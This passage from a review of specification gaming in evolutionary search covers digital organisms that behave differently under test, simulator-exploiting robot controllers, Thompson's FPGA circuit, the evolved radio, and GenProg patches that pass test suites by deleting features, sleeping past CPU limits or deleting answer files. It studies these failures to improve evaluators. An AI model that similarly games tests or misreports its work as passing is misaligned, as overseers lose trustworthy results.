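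The test environment always used the same inputs. Some mutants passed the test because they stopped copying when they received those inputs, but they copied quickly under normal conditions. Ofria's procedure deleted mutants that copied quickly everywhere and kept those whose speed depended on the inputs.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed, its descendants kept benefiting long after the test.

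In his final repair, Ofria dropped the separate test. He tracked the actual copying rate along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Random inputs had removed one difference between the test and normal life, but the test still sampled an organism's behaviour only once, and that behaviour varied. Tracking the organisms while they lived let Ofria directly measure the copying rate he wanted to control.

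### The reality gap

In these cases somebody eventually noticed the exploit, usually because a score was suspiciously good or the winning candidate looked absurd. Lehman and colleagues asked specifically for surprises and chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so their collection cannot show how often exploits occur. It would also miss exploits that nobody recognized. Evolutionary robotics offers a more systematic check, because researchers can evolve a controller in simulation and then run it on a real robot. They call the difference between its simulated and real behaviour the reality gap.

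Rodney Brooks predicted in 1992 that programs working well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how far careful simulation could prevent this. They used the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and based their simulator on measurements of its motors and sensors.

The candidates were small neural networks that controlled the robot's wheels. The robot had to drive fast and straight among obstacles in one task and approach a lamp in the other. Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times on each task at each of three noise levels: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. Each of the 30 runs had 1,000 evaluations. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot and gave them two marks out of 10, one for the quality of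 the behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. The table gives the average marks.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality in simulation | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality in simulation | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

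Across both tasks, controllers evolved with realistic noise scored an average of 7.9 for how well they matched reality, compared with 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with double noise. The researchers gave these scores by eye, and scores within the same group differed by as much as five points. The direction of the result is the same in both tasks, but the exact size of the difference deserves little weight.

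The wrong noise level in a simulator can create a flaw that controllers exploit. Without noise, a simulated robot responds identically every time it meets the same situation. One controller used this to turn exactly 90 degrees at each wall and circle the room indefinitely. It earned a good score even though it was blind on one side. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on its blind side.

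The other controller depended on excess noise in the simulator. Like Braitenberg's robot, it had two light sensors that each drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to register. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. The real robot, with less noise, jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. The controller scored 2 for its match with reality, the lowest of all 30.

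This is why adding noise helps only up to a point. Random variation removes the reward for tricks that need exact repetition, but a controller can also come to depend on unrealistic variation in the simulator. A simpler effect was also present: each evaluation had only two trials, so without noise a brittle controller could get a very high score from lucky starting positions.

Poor transfer does not always mean gaming. A simulator may be wrong about every controller, so that even a randomly chosen one would behave differently on the real robot. Gaming requires selection to favour controllers whose performance the simulator overestimates. One sign would be that controllers with better simulated behaviour match reality less well. Jakobi and colleagues' marks give a hint of this for the 15 lamp-seekers, with a correlation of about −0.4 after allowing for the noise level, but the correlation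 is close to zero for the 15 obstacle avoiders. Both samples are too small to settle the matter.

The outcome was also milder than Brooks had predicted. Throughout the project, Jakobi and colleagues never saw a controller whose real behaviour bore no resemblance to its simulated behaviour. They report mixed results from other groups. Controllers evolved with a crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently in reality. But networks evolved in simulation to recognize landmarks by sonar behaved very similarly on real robots and were only slightly less successful.

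In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) hypothesised that the best controllers in simulation often score well because of badly modelled phenomena. They selected controllers both for a high simulated score and for a small difference between simulated and real behaviour. Testing every candidate on a robot would have taken too long, so their algorithm tested a few and used the results to predict how well the others would transfer. On a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker, about ten physical experiments were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well.

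Other remedies leave the simulator as it is and finish the search on the robot. Controllers that Nolfi and colleagues had evolved for the Khepera transferred badly, but Jakobi and colleagues note that a few more generations on the real robot made them successful. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) used simulated evolution to build a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot. When the robot was damaged, it tried gaits from the repertoire in the real world and, Lehman and colleagues recount, found a working one in under two minutes.

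All these methods depend on how much of reality researchers can practically measure or test. The Khepera robot was unusually easy to simulate because its motors were accurate and its arena was simple. Jakobi and colleagues expected their approach to become impractical fairly quickly for robots that interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways, and they still recommended evolution on the physical machine for those robots.

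## Circuits and molecules selected in the physical world

A search that tests its candidates on physical equipment has no reality gap, because it uses no simulator that could be wrong. But its evaluator includes everything that can affect the measured result. For a circuit judged by its output voltage, that means the particular chip, the room temperature, the power supply, the measuring instruments and any other equipment switched on nearby.

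Researchers who evolved circuits in the 1990s saw an advantage in testing them on real hardware. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, points out that circuit simulators assume conventional uses of components and leave out much of their physics. Testing on real hardware can be faster, and it lets a search use effects that a simulator would omit, such as small differences in delay between gates, the closeness of two components or fluctuations on the power lines.

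### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex worked with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can rearrange. His chip had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each of which could compute a simple logic function and pass signals to its four neighbours. For *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he used one corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that specified what those cells did and how they were connected.

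The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and hold its output steady at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than the delays of its parts, which many people thought impossible.

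Thompson fed each candidate ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each frequency in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones, whichever of them produced the higher voltage.

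The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected a flaw in the integrator, which measured the circuits' output. A plain wire from input to output should have scored zero, because its voltage is high half the time for either tone. But the integrator was slightly sensitive to frequency, and the values of the constants imply that its readings for a wire differed by about 0.7% between the two tones. Thompson found that without the correction, circuits that copied their input earned a small score and the search could not get past them. Those circuits were gaming the measuring instrument on a very small scale.

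Thompson had also tried a cruder evaluator that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed because slight improvements did not raise the score.

The population had 50 circuits and each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation, which was random, produced a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

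To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. Fixing one of them made the circuit fail badly, although that cell's output went nowhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis showed that they lay on or beside signal paths whose exact delays were important. The source of the timing remained uncertain, but one candidate is parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a small amount of charge.

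Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson's measurements show a milder failure. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage a small fraction of the time.

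The circuit's dependence on one piece of silicon was also partial. Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

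### Whether a fragile circuit is an exploit

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, so it was not an exploit, which has to miss the intended goal. He had set out to let evolution use the physical behaviour of silicon freely, and he wrote that nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to work at temperatures it had never been exposed to. But if a manufacturer wanted a design for thousands of chips, the goal would include portability, and a test on a single chip would be flawed because it could not measure that.

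Even for the manufacturer, Thompson's fragile circuit would differ from the wire, which scored above zero because of the integrator's error. A portable circuit with the same output would have scored just as well as the fragile one. Fragile designs were probably far more common, and so easier to find, because a portable circuit can't rely on any property that varies from chip to chip.

To penalize fragile circuits, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all of them. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would lose points on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would be no slower. Thompson warned that success was not certain because no set of test conditions could include every combination.

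He later built such an apparatus, which he called the Evolvatron, and in 1998 described its preliminary results as encouraging. Thompson and Layzell (2000) pursued the same aim in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Researchers then lost their main tool for this work, because the manufacturer discontinued the chip and the configuration formats of newer FPGAs were secret.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated some of the early work after other researchers had reverse-engineered the format of a modern chip. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. An oscillator that they evolved on one chip, however, produced no output on two other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on a third.

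Their fitness function also did not measure whether the pulses were evenly spaced, as an oscillator's should be. It counted how many times per second the voltage rose past a threshold and rewarded closeness to a target count. The best circuit reached the target with dips at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency later wandered by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues list the one-second test as one possible cause among several, so it is not certain that the lack of a spacing requirement explains the irregularity.

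### The evolved radio

Measuring equipment is difficult to attach to the inside of an FPGA, so Layzell built the evolvable motherboard, a board of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination. A computer could set all the switches in less than a millisecond, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*.

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment to evolve a circuit from ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. This gave the search nothing to select, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. To get evolution started, he then rewarded any output amplitude, even if the signal was just noise.

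The resulting fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a otherwise

Here a is the amplitude of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio f_min/f_max is the lowest frequency among those samples divided by the highest, so it equals 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady. The expression in brackets is largest when f is exactly on target. A converter turned frequency into voltage, with k set so that 25 kHz corresponded to 3 volts.

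Some circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

The evaluator's amplitude term rewarded amplifiers of any kind, which gave the search a path to circuits that could pick up a faint signal. But it cannot explain the high scores by itself. If a is in volts, like the frequency part, a signal of 50 millivolts adds only 0.05, while a steady 25 kHz signal adds 3. A circuit that picks up a 30-millivolt signal averaging 24 kHz, with a ratio of 0.9 between its lowest and highest frequencies, would score 0.03 + 0.9 × 2.88, or about 2.62, almost all of it from the frequency part.

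The frequency part of the test took 20 samples at 100-microsecond intervals, which cover only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the target tone. A radio signal that drifted a great deal over a second could be steady enough over that time to score well. A longer test would probably have lowered these circuits' scores by giving the frequency more time to vary. Layzell had set the 60 Hz limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, but it did not exclude interference from computers.

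A radio also needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the copper tracks of the motherboard as the aerial and connected them to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near the board.

Popular accounts have simplified the story. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes one circuit that "hacked the system" by passing a computer's hum straight into an oscilloscope. Dharna and colleagues also describe a single circuit, with a near-perfect score, but Bird and Layzell write of "some of the circuits" and of high fitness. The automatic score came from the frequency converter and a measurement of amplitude, while the researchers used the oscilloscope to discover the problem. The 2003 article by Bird and colleagues appeared with an editing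 error that implied the experimenters had built the aerial, and the journal printed a correction.

Retellings also tend to omit the successful runs. In 10 of the 20 runs, the same flawed score led evolution to the intended solution, a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell do not say how many runs produced radios, so we can't assume that the other ten were all cases of gaming.

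Some of the real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and could be restarted only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and they failed when he disconnected it. Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group working on evolved designs, told Salon that circuits evolved with a faulty power wire often stopped working once somebody repaired it.

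Bird and Layzell welcomed the radio because they were interested in how new sense organs arise. They argued that a simulation could not have produced it, since a programmer has to decide in advance which signals a simulated circuit can detect. They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a solution of iron salts, forming fine metal threads, and increased the current whenever the threads responded as he wished. In about half a day he had trained them to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The selection took place in the dish, and no program generated the candidates.

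### Shrinking RNA

Molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors can evolve in a test tube without a computer. In *An extracellular Darwinian experiment with a self-duplicating nucleic acid molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new strands. After a short time they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, where copying continued. They repeated the transfer 74 times, shortening the intervals as they went, so the strands that copied fastest made up more and more of each sample.

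By the last transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The virus needs the missing genes to infect a cell and make new viruses, but in the tube the researchers supplied the enzyme and no cell had to be infected. The shortened RNA multiplied about 15 times as fast as the original. A strand with 17% of the length takes about a sixth of the time to copy at the same speed, which explains a factor of about six, and faster copying supplied the rest. (Many retellings give the final length as 218 units. The full Qβ genome has about 4,200, so that would be a loss of 95% and cannot describe the same molecule.)

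Mills and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if rapid copying was the only requirement, so this was not gaming. But the short strands are a serious problem for anyone who wants the RNA to do something else. *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites* (Matsumura and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments with RNA that could carry out a chemical reaction. In an ordinary tube, short strands that only copied themselves took over. The researchers then divided the mixture into tiny droplets, kept those in which the reaction had taken place, pooled their contents and repeated the cycle. The working RNA survived because droplets full of short strands produced no reaction and were discarded.

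### Peptides that bind the wrong thing

Biologists use phage display to search for peptides, short chains of amino acids, that bind a chosen target. They start with around a billion phages (viruses that infect bacteria), most carrying a different peptide on their surface. They pour the phages into a plastic well coated with the target, wash away those that do not stick, and multiply the rest in bacteria. After three or four rounds, they sequence the phages that have become common.

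Suppose that a fraction b of a phage's copies survives the washing and that each survivor leaves g offspring in the bacteria. After r rounds its numbers have changed by a factor of

(b × g)ʳ

The researchers care only about the part of b that comes from binding the target, but a phage that sticks to the plastic also has a high b. A phage that survives washing only by chance but leaves ten times as many offspring does as well as one that survives ten times as often and grows normally. After three rounds, either has increased 1,000-fold relative to an ordinary phage. Researchers use the term target-unrelated peptides for those that are selected because their phages stick to the plastic or leave more offspring.

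In 1995, Adey and colleagues described phages that bound plastic. The phages' peptides were rich in the amino acids tryptophan and tyrosine, and stuck to both polystyrene and PVC.

The growth advantage can be unrelated to the peptide. In *A target-unrelated peptide in an M13 phage display library*, Brammer and colleagues (2008) were looking for zinc-binding peptides and repeatedly found the same seven-amino-acid sequence. It did not bind zinc, and other laboratories had found it with different targets. Phages that carried it became more common even when no target was present. They traced this to a mutation elsewhere in the phage's DNA, near the gene for a replication protein. Phages given the mutation but no peptide also multiplied faster, while phages with the peptide but not the mutation grew normally.

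In *Prospective identification of parasitic sequences in phage display screens*, Matochko and colleagues (2014) measured how widespread the problem was. They multiplied a popular commercial library in bacteria without exposing it to any target, then sequenced the results. From a library of a billion peptides, they identified 770 that multiplied unusually quickly. Of these, 197 had already appeared in published searches that used the same library. Fast growers made up less than 0.01% of the library's diversity, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why so many had appeared.

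This is better evidence about frequency than a collection of anecdotes, because the researchers identified the fast growers independently of the published results. The published searches had selected for growth as well as binding. This does not mean that all 197 reports were wrong, since many of the peptides had been shown to bind their targets, and a phage can both bind well and grow quickly.

The usual countermeasures deal with the two parts of the formula separately. To remove phages that bind plastic, researchers use counter-selection: they first pass the library over an uncoated well and keep only the phages that do not stick. To detect fast growers, they run the same rounds without the target and distrust any sequence that becomes common in both experiments. Matochko and colleagues showed that growing phages in separate droplets largely prevents fast growers from crowding out the rest.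 Finally, researchers can test the purified peptide's binding directly, which gives a result that does not depend on how well the phage grew.

### You get what you screen for

Directed evolution applies the same approach to enzymes. Researchers mutate a gene, produce thousands of variants of its enzyme in bacteria, measure each variant, and start the next round with the genes of the best ones. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, has often repeated the field's maxim that "you get what you screen for."

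The maxim reflects a practical difficulty. Measuring an enzyme's intended reaction thousands of times may be slow or expensive, so researchers often replace the molecule it is meant to act on with a similar one that releases a coloured dye when cut. Some mutations improve the enzyme's fit to the dye but do little for its activity on the real molecule. Properties that nobody measures can also get worse from one round to the next, since most random mutations are harmful and the screen removes only variants whose defects it can detect.

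The direct remedy is to measure the neglected property. In *Directed evolution of a thermostable esterase*, Giver and colleagues (1998) screened variants of an enzyme for both heat tolerance and activity at ordinary temperatures. After six generations, the enzyme's melting temperature had risen by more than 14 °C, with no loss of activity at lower temperatures.

Counter-selection can be very precise when researchers know which wrong answer to exclude. Jenison and colleagues (1994), in *High-resolution molecular discrimination by RNA*, searched for RNA that binds theophylline, an asthma drug that differs from caffeine by one methyl group. They let the RNA bind to theophylline fixed on a column, then washed the column with caffeine to remove the strands that also bound caffeine. The RNA they selected bound theophylline more than 10,000 times as strongly as caffeine.

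## Genetic program repair and the tests it was scored on

Automated program repair searches for fixes to a bug and uses a test suite to choose between them, roughly as a screen selects enzyme variants. The results are easier to audit than an evolved circuit because anyone can download a published fix, rerun it and read what it changed. Several research groups have done this, and their counts show how common exploits are compared with solutions.

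### How GenProg looks for a fix

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and a colleague introduced GenProg in 2009. A user gives it a buggy program and a test suite. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others pass, and they are there to protect behaviour that already works. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), describe roughly these steps:

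1. GenProg records which statements each test executes and concentrates on those that run during failing tests.
2. It generates a population of patches, each a set of random edits at those places. An edit deletes a statement or copies one from elsewhere in the same program. (The first version could also swap two statements.)
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and computes a weighted count of the passes.
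4. Patches with higher counts are likelier to become parents, and GenProg mixes and mutates them to make the next generation.
5. The search stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out. GenProg then trims any edits that the winning patch does not need.

GenProg builds its repairs only from code already in the program, on the assumption that logic that is wrong in one place is probably right somewhere else.

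Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every test, and correct if it fixes the bug. A plausible but incorrect patch is an exploit, and researchers call this problem overfitting.

For most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark, the unrepaired program fails only one test, so a partial repair scores no higher than no repair. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that a genetic search with so few score differences to guide it can easily become random search. RSRepair, a similar tool that replaces evolution with random edits, reportedly needed fewer attempts than GenProg. Wrong patches that pass every test score the same as correct ones, so which kind the search finds depends largely on which is more common, as it would in random sampling.

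### Tests with gaps

MIT Lincoln Labs once tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers, Lehman and colleagues recount. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. For an output y₁, y₂, …, yₘ, this means

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1

GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring elements to compare, so no comparison can fail. The table shows how several possible checks would treat different outputs when the input is 3, 1, 3.

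| Output | Neighbours in order | Same length as input | Same distinct values | Same items, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 1, 1, 1 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 1, 1, 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3, 1, 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 1, 3, 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last check alone would accept a program that leaves its input unchanged, but combined with the first check, it allows only one output for each input. The suite still tests only the listed inputs, so a program could sort those correctly and fail on others.

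The gap was different in the experiment where a candidate deleted the answer files. Every candidate then got the same perfect score, so selection stopped working and the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its rivals. The experimenters noticed because many candidates with perfect scores appeared at once, and the code was still clearly broken when they read it.

In another project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and sleeping does not count as processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

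Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the experimenters eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour. On a larger set of bugs, closing the gaps worked less well.

### The audit of 2015

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in eight large open-source programs, for about $8 each. Qi and colleagues reran all 414 reported patches and found that 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test they had supposedly passed.

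All 304 patches were for two programs. One was libtiff, which processes images. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", without checking the image. As a result, 137 wrong patches passed.

The other was php, the interpreter for the PHP language, where 167 of 196 patches failed. The script that ran php's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's test code ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that tested it. The test code also discarded the part of the result that records a crash, so a patch that crashed the test script counted as a success.

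That left 110 plausible patches. Only five were correct, and they fixed two bugs. For each incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposed the fault.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality. Typically, the only test of a feature covered a case where it failed, so a patch that removed the feature passed the suite. One patch to libtiff removed a faulty check for integer overflow, reopening a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Developers can work with thin test suites because they know what the features are for and don't want to remove them.

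Of the 105 bugs, GenProg fixed two and found no patch for 50. For 37, it got a patch past faulty test code, and for the other 16, a wrong patch passed a weak test suite. The evaluator therefore failed for 53 bugs, or about half. That is a high rate for such a limited search, but it does not show that almost any evaluator would fail. The benchmark was also a little odd, since 36 of the "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the software did.

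### Kali, which can only remove things

Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler tool, Kali. It can make an if-condition always true or always false, insert an early return, or delete a statement. Kali doesn't use evolution. It tries fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug in a fixed order and accepts a patch that passes the tests. They ran it with the repaired test code.

The table compares it with GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a non-random relative of GenProg. RSRepair's developers had tried it only on 24 of the bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed.

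| System | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others on both counts by trying a fixed list of deletions, so evolution was unnecessary for finding these exploits. Deleting code is occasionally the right fix. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers' own fix also just removed an if statement. For 78 of the 105 bugs, Kali found no deletion that passed the tests, so many ordinary test suites could not be gamed this way.

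Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would help GenProg by repairing its test code, adding tests that exposed every wrong patch, and rerunning the searches that had produced those patches. GenProg then produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them incorrect, and it produced no patches once two more tests were added.

The likely reason is that GenProg could seldom have produced the right patch. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were also in GenProg's. A study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, which Qi and colleagues cite, found that existing lines of code could supply only 3% to 17% of them. When the search can't reach the intended solution, closing every gap in the tests leaves it with nothing to return, which is still better for a user than a patch that quietly removes a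 security check.

### Patches on tests they had not seen

Smith and colleagues, who included Le Goues, ran a more controlled test on buggy programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote the first, six to nine tests based on the task description. A tool called KLEE generated most of the second, which exercised every branch of a model solution. GenProg searched for patches using the first suite, and the researchers scored those patches on the second.

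GenProg found patches for 466 of 778 programs. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and RSRepair's median was the same. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break held-out behaviour as to fix it.

One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. This time GenProg searched with the KLEE suite, and one of its patches returned the third number whenever the first was larger than the second. Only one of the suite's six tests met that condition. Its input was 2, 0, 1, so the third number was the median. On the instructor's tests, however, the patched program answered 8 for the input 6, 2, 8 and 2 for the input 8, 6, 2. It failed two of the seven instructor tests, while the student's original had failed one.

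With a different random seed, GenProg instead added a line that returned the third number when no other case applied. Smith and colleagues call this repair reasonable, and it is correct for every input. The program, the tests and the top score were the same in both runs, so the random seed determined whether GenProg found the exploit or the solution.

The study also varied the tests. Patches did better on held-out tests when GenProg had searched with a larger share of the suite. The instructor's tests also led to much better patches than the KLEE tests, even though the KLEE tests covered every branch of the model solution. For example, many of KLEE's inputs for the median task contained repeated numbers, which hid ordering mistakes.

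Students also overfitted to the tests. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were, and their final versions did not differ significantly from GenProg's on the held-out suite. They were beginners working on programs of a couple of dozen lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

### Wrong patches for every right one

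The audits described so far covered only the patches that a search returned. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted how many wrong and right patches there were to find. They used SPR and its successor Prophet, two non-evolutionary systems that change conditions, replace values and insert statements according to templates. Both normally stop at the first plausible patch, but Long and Rinard let them run for 12 hours per bug and recorded every plausible patch they found.

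Of the 69 real bugs in GenProg's benchmark, 45 had no correct patch in any of the search spaces. The table covers Prophet's results on the other 24, 13 in php and 11 in other programs. The last two columns show how many plausible patches were found and how many of those were correct.

| Prophet's search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Bugs where a correct patch came first | Plausible / correct, other programs | Plausible / correct, php |
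|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 2,564 / 7 | 285 / 18 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 10,968 / 6 | 447 / 13 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 1,229 / 7 | 117 / 10 |
| 2,000 statements, all extensions | 24 | 6 | 7,919 / 5 | 183 / 6 |

In the standard space of 200 statements, Prophet found about 370 plausible patches for each correct one outside php, and about 16 in php. SPR's figures were similar. These ratios pool several bugs, so a few bugs with very many plausible patches may dominate them.

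Long and Rinard attribute the difference between php and the rest to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs in the benchmark have between 12 and 773. For three php bugs, the suite rejected everything except correct patches. The programs differ in other ways, but the explanation agrees with what Smith and colleagues found when they varied the number of tests directly.

Larger search spaces did not help. The largest contained a correct patch for all 24 bugs, yet Prophet's first patch was correct for only six of them, down from 15. For 11 of the other 18, a wrong patch passed the tests first, and for seven, time ran out. Richer conditions were especially harmful because they gave Prophet many more ways to write an if statement that happened to fit the tests. They raised the ratio outside php from about 370 to about 1,800. Adding only more statements lowered the ratio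 to about 180 because Prophet searched less of the space in 12 hours, but its first patch was also correct for fewer bugs.

The order of the search mattered a great deal. A random pick from the pooled patches outside php would be correct about once in 370 tries, but in the standard space Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for five of those 11 bugs. Prophet orders candidates using a statistical model of patches written by human developers. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, and its first plausible patch was correct for 11 of the 24 bugs, against 15 for Prophet. Both systems accepted any patch that passed the tests, but they found correct ones sooner because their ordering used information that the tests lacked.

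### What GenProg's developers and later researchers found

GenProg's developers responded in part with further measurements. They had argued that trimming a patch to its essential edits reduces overfitting, but Le Goues's study with Smith found no such effect. In the same study, letting several patches for the same bug vote on each output brought little or no improvement because the patches were too alike. Forrest and Weimer co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection, which includes the stories of the empty list and the sleeping programs. Qi and colleagues write that the benchmark's developers knew about the faults in the test code and were correcting them.

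Repair by logical reasoning has the same weakness. Some tools run a program on symbols in place of numbers, work out what condition a fix must satisfy, and construct code that satisfies it. Le, Thung and colleagues, including Le Goues, found in a 2018 article that these tools overfit, because they derive the condition from the tests and so leave out any requirement the tests don't check.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found on 224 Java bugs that automatically generating extra tests could change the patch but was not effective at turning wrong patches into right ones. Each new test needs a correct expected output as well as an input. If the expected outputs come from the buggy program, the tests can catch a patch that breaks something that used to work, but they can't show whether the patch fixed the bug.

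Overfitting remains an open problem now that language models write many of the patches. *ComPass* (2026) still calls it a significant challenge and notes that developers have to inspect overfitted patches by hand. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review 33 studies, from GenProg to present-day coding agents. They don't give a single rate of wrong patches because the studies sampled and judged patches differently. They also warn that the ratios from SPR and Prophet apply only to those systems. When a language model samples many patches, both right and wrong ones have more chances to pass the tests, and the old counts do not predict the proportion of each.

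Current evaluators also reject correct patches. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, looked for cases where a model had exactly reproduced the developer's own fix, which should pass. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model trained for repair, had done so, the archived results recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's as failures. Rejecting correct patches raises the ratio of wrong to right patches among those a test suite accepts, even if it accepts no additional wrong ones.

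## Evolutionary search that uses a language model to write candidates

GenProg could build repairs only from code already in the program, so it could not produce the correct patch for most bugs. AlphaEvolve and similar systems do not have this limit, because the language model that writes their edits can produce lines that are not already in the program.

These hybrids are mixed evidence on whether gaming is generic. The selection is evolutionary, but the candidates come from a neural network trained on a great deal of human code, including test code. An exploit found this way shows that evolutionary selection does not prevent gaming, but not that random edits would have reached the same exploit. In some cases, it is possible to tell from the code whether they would have.

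### How the hybrids work

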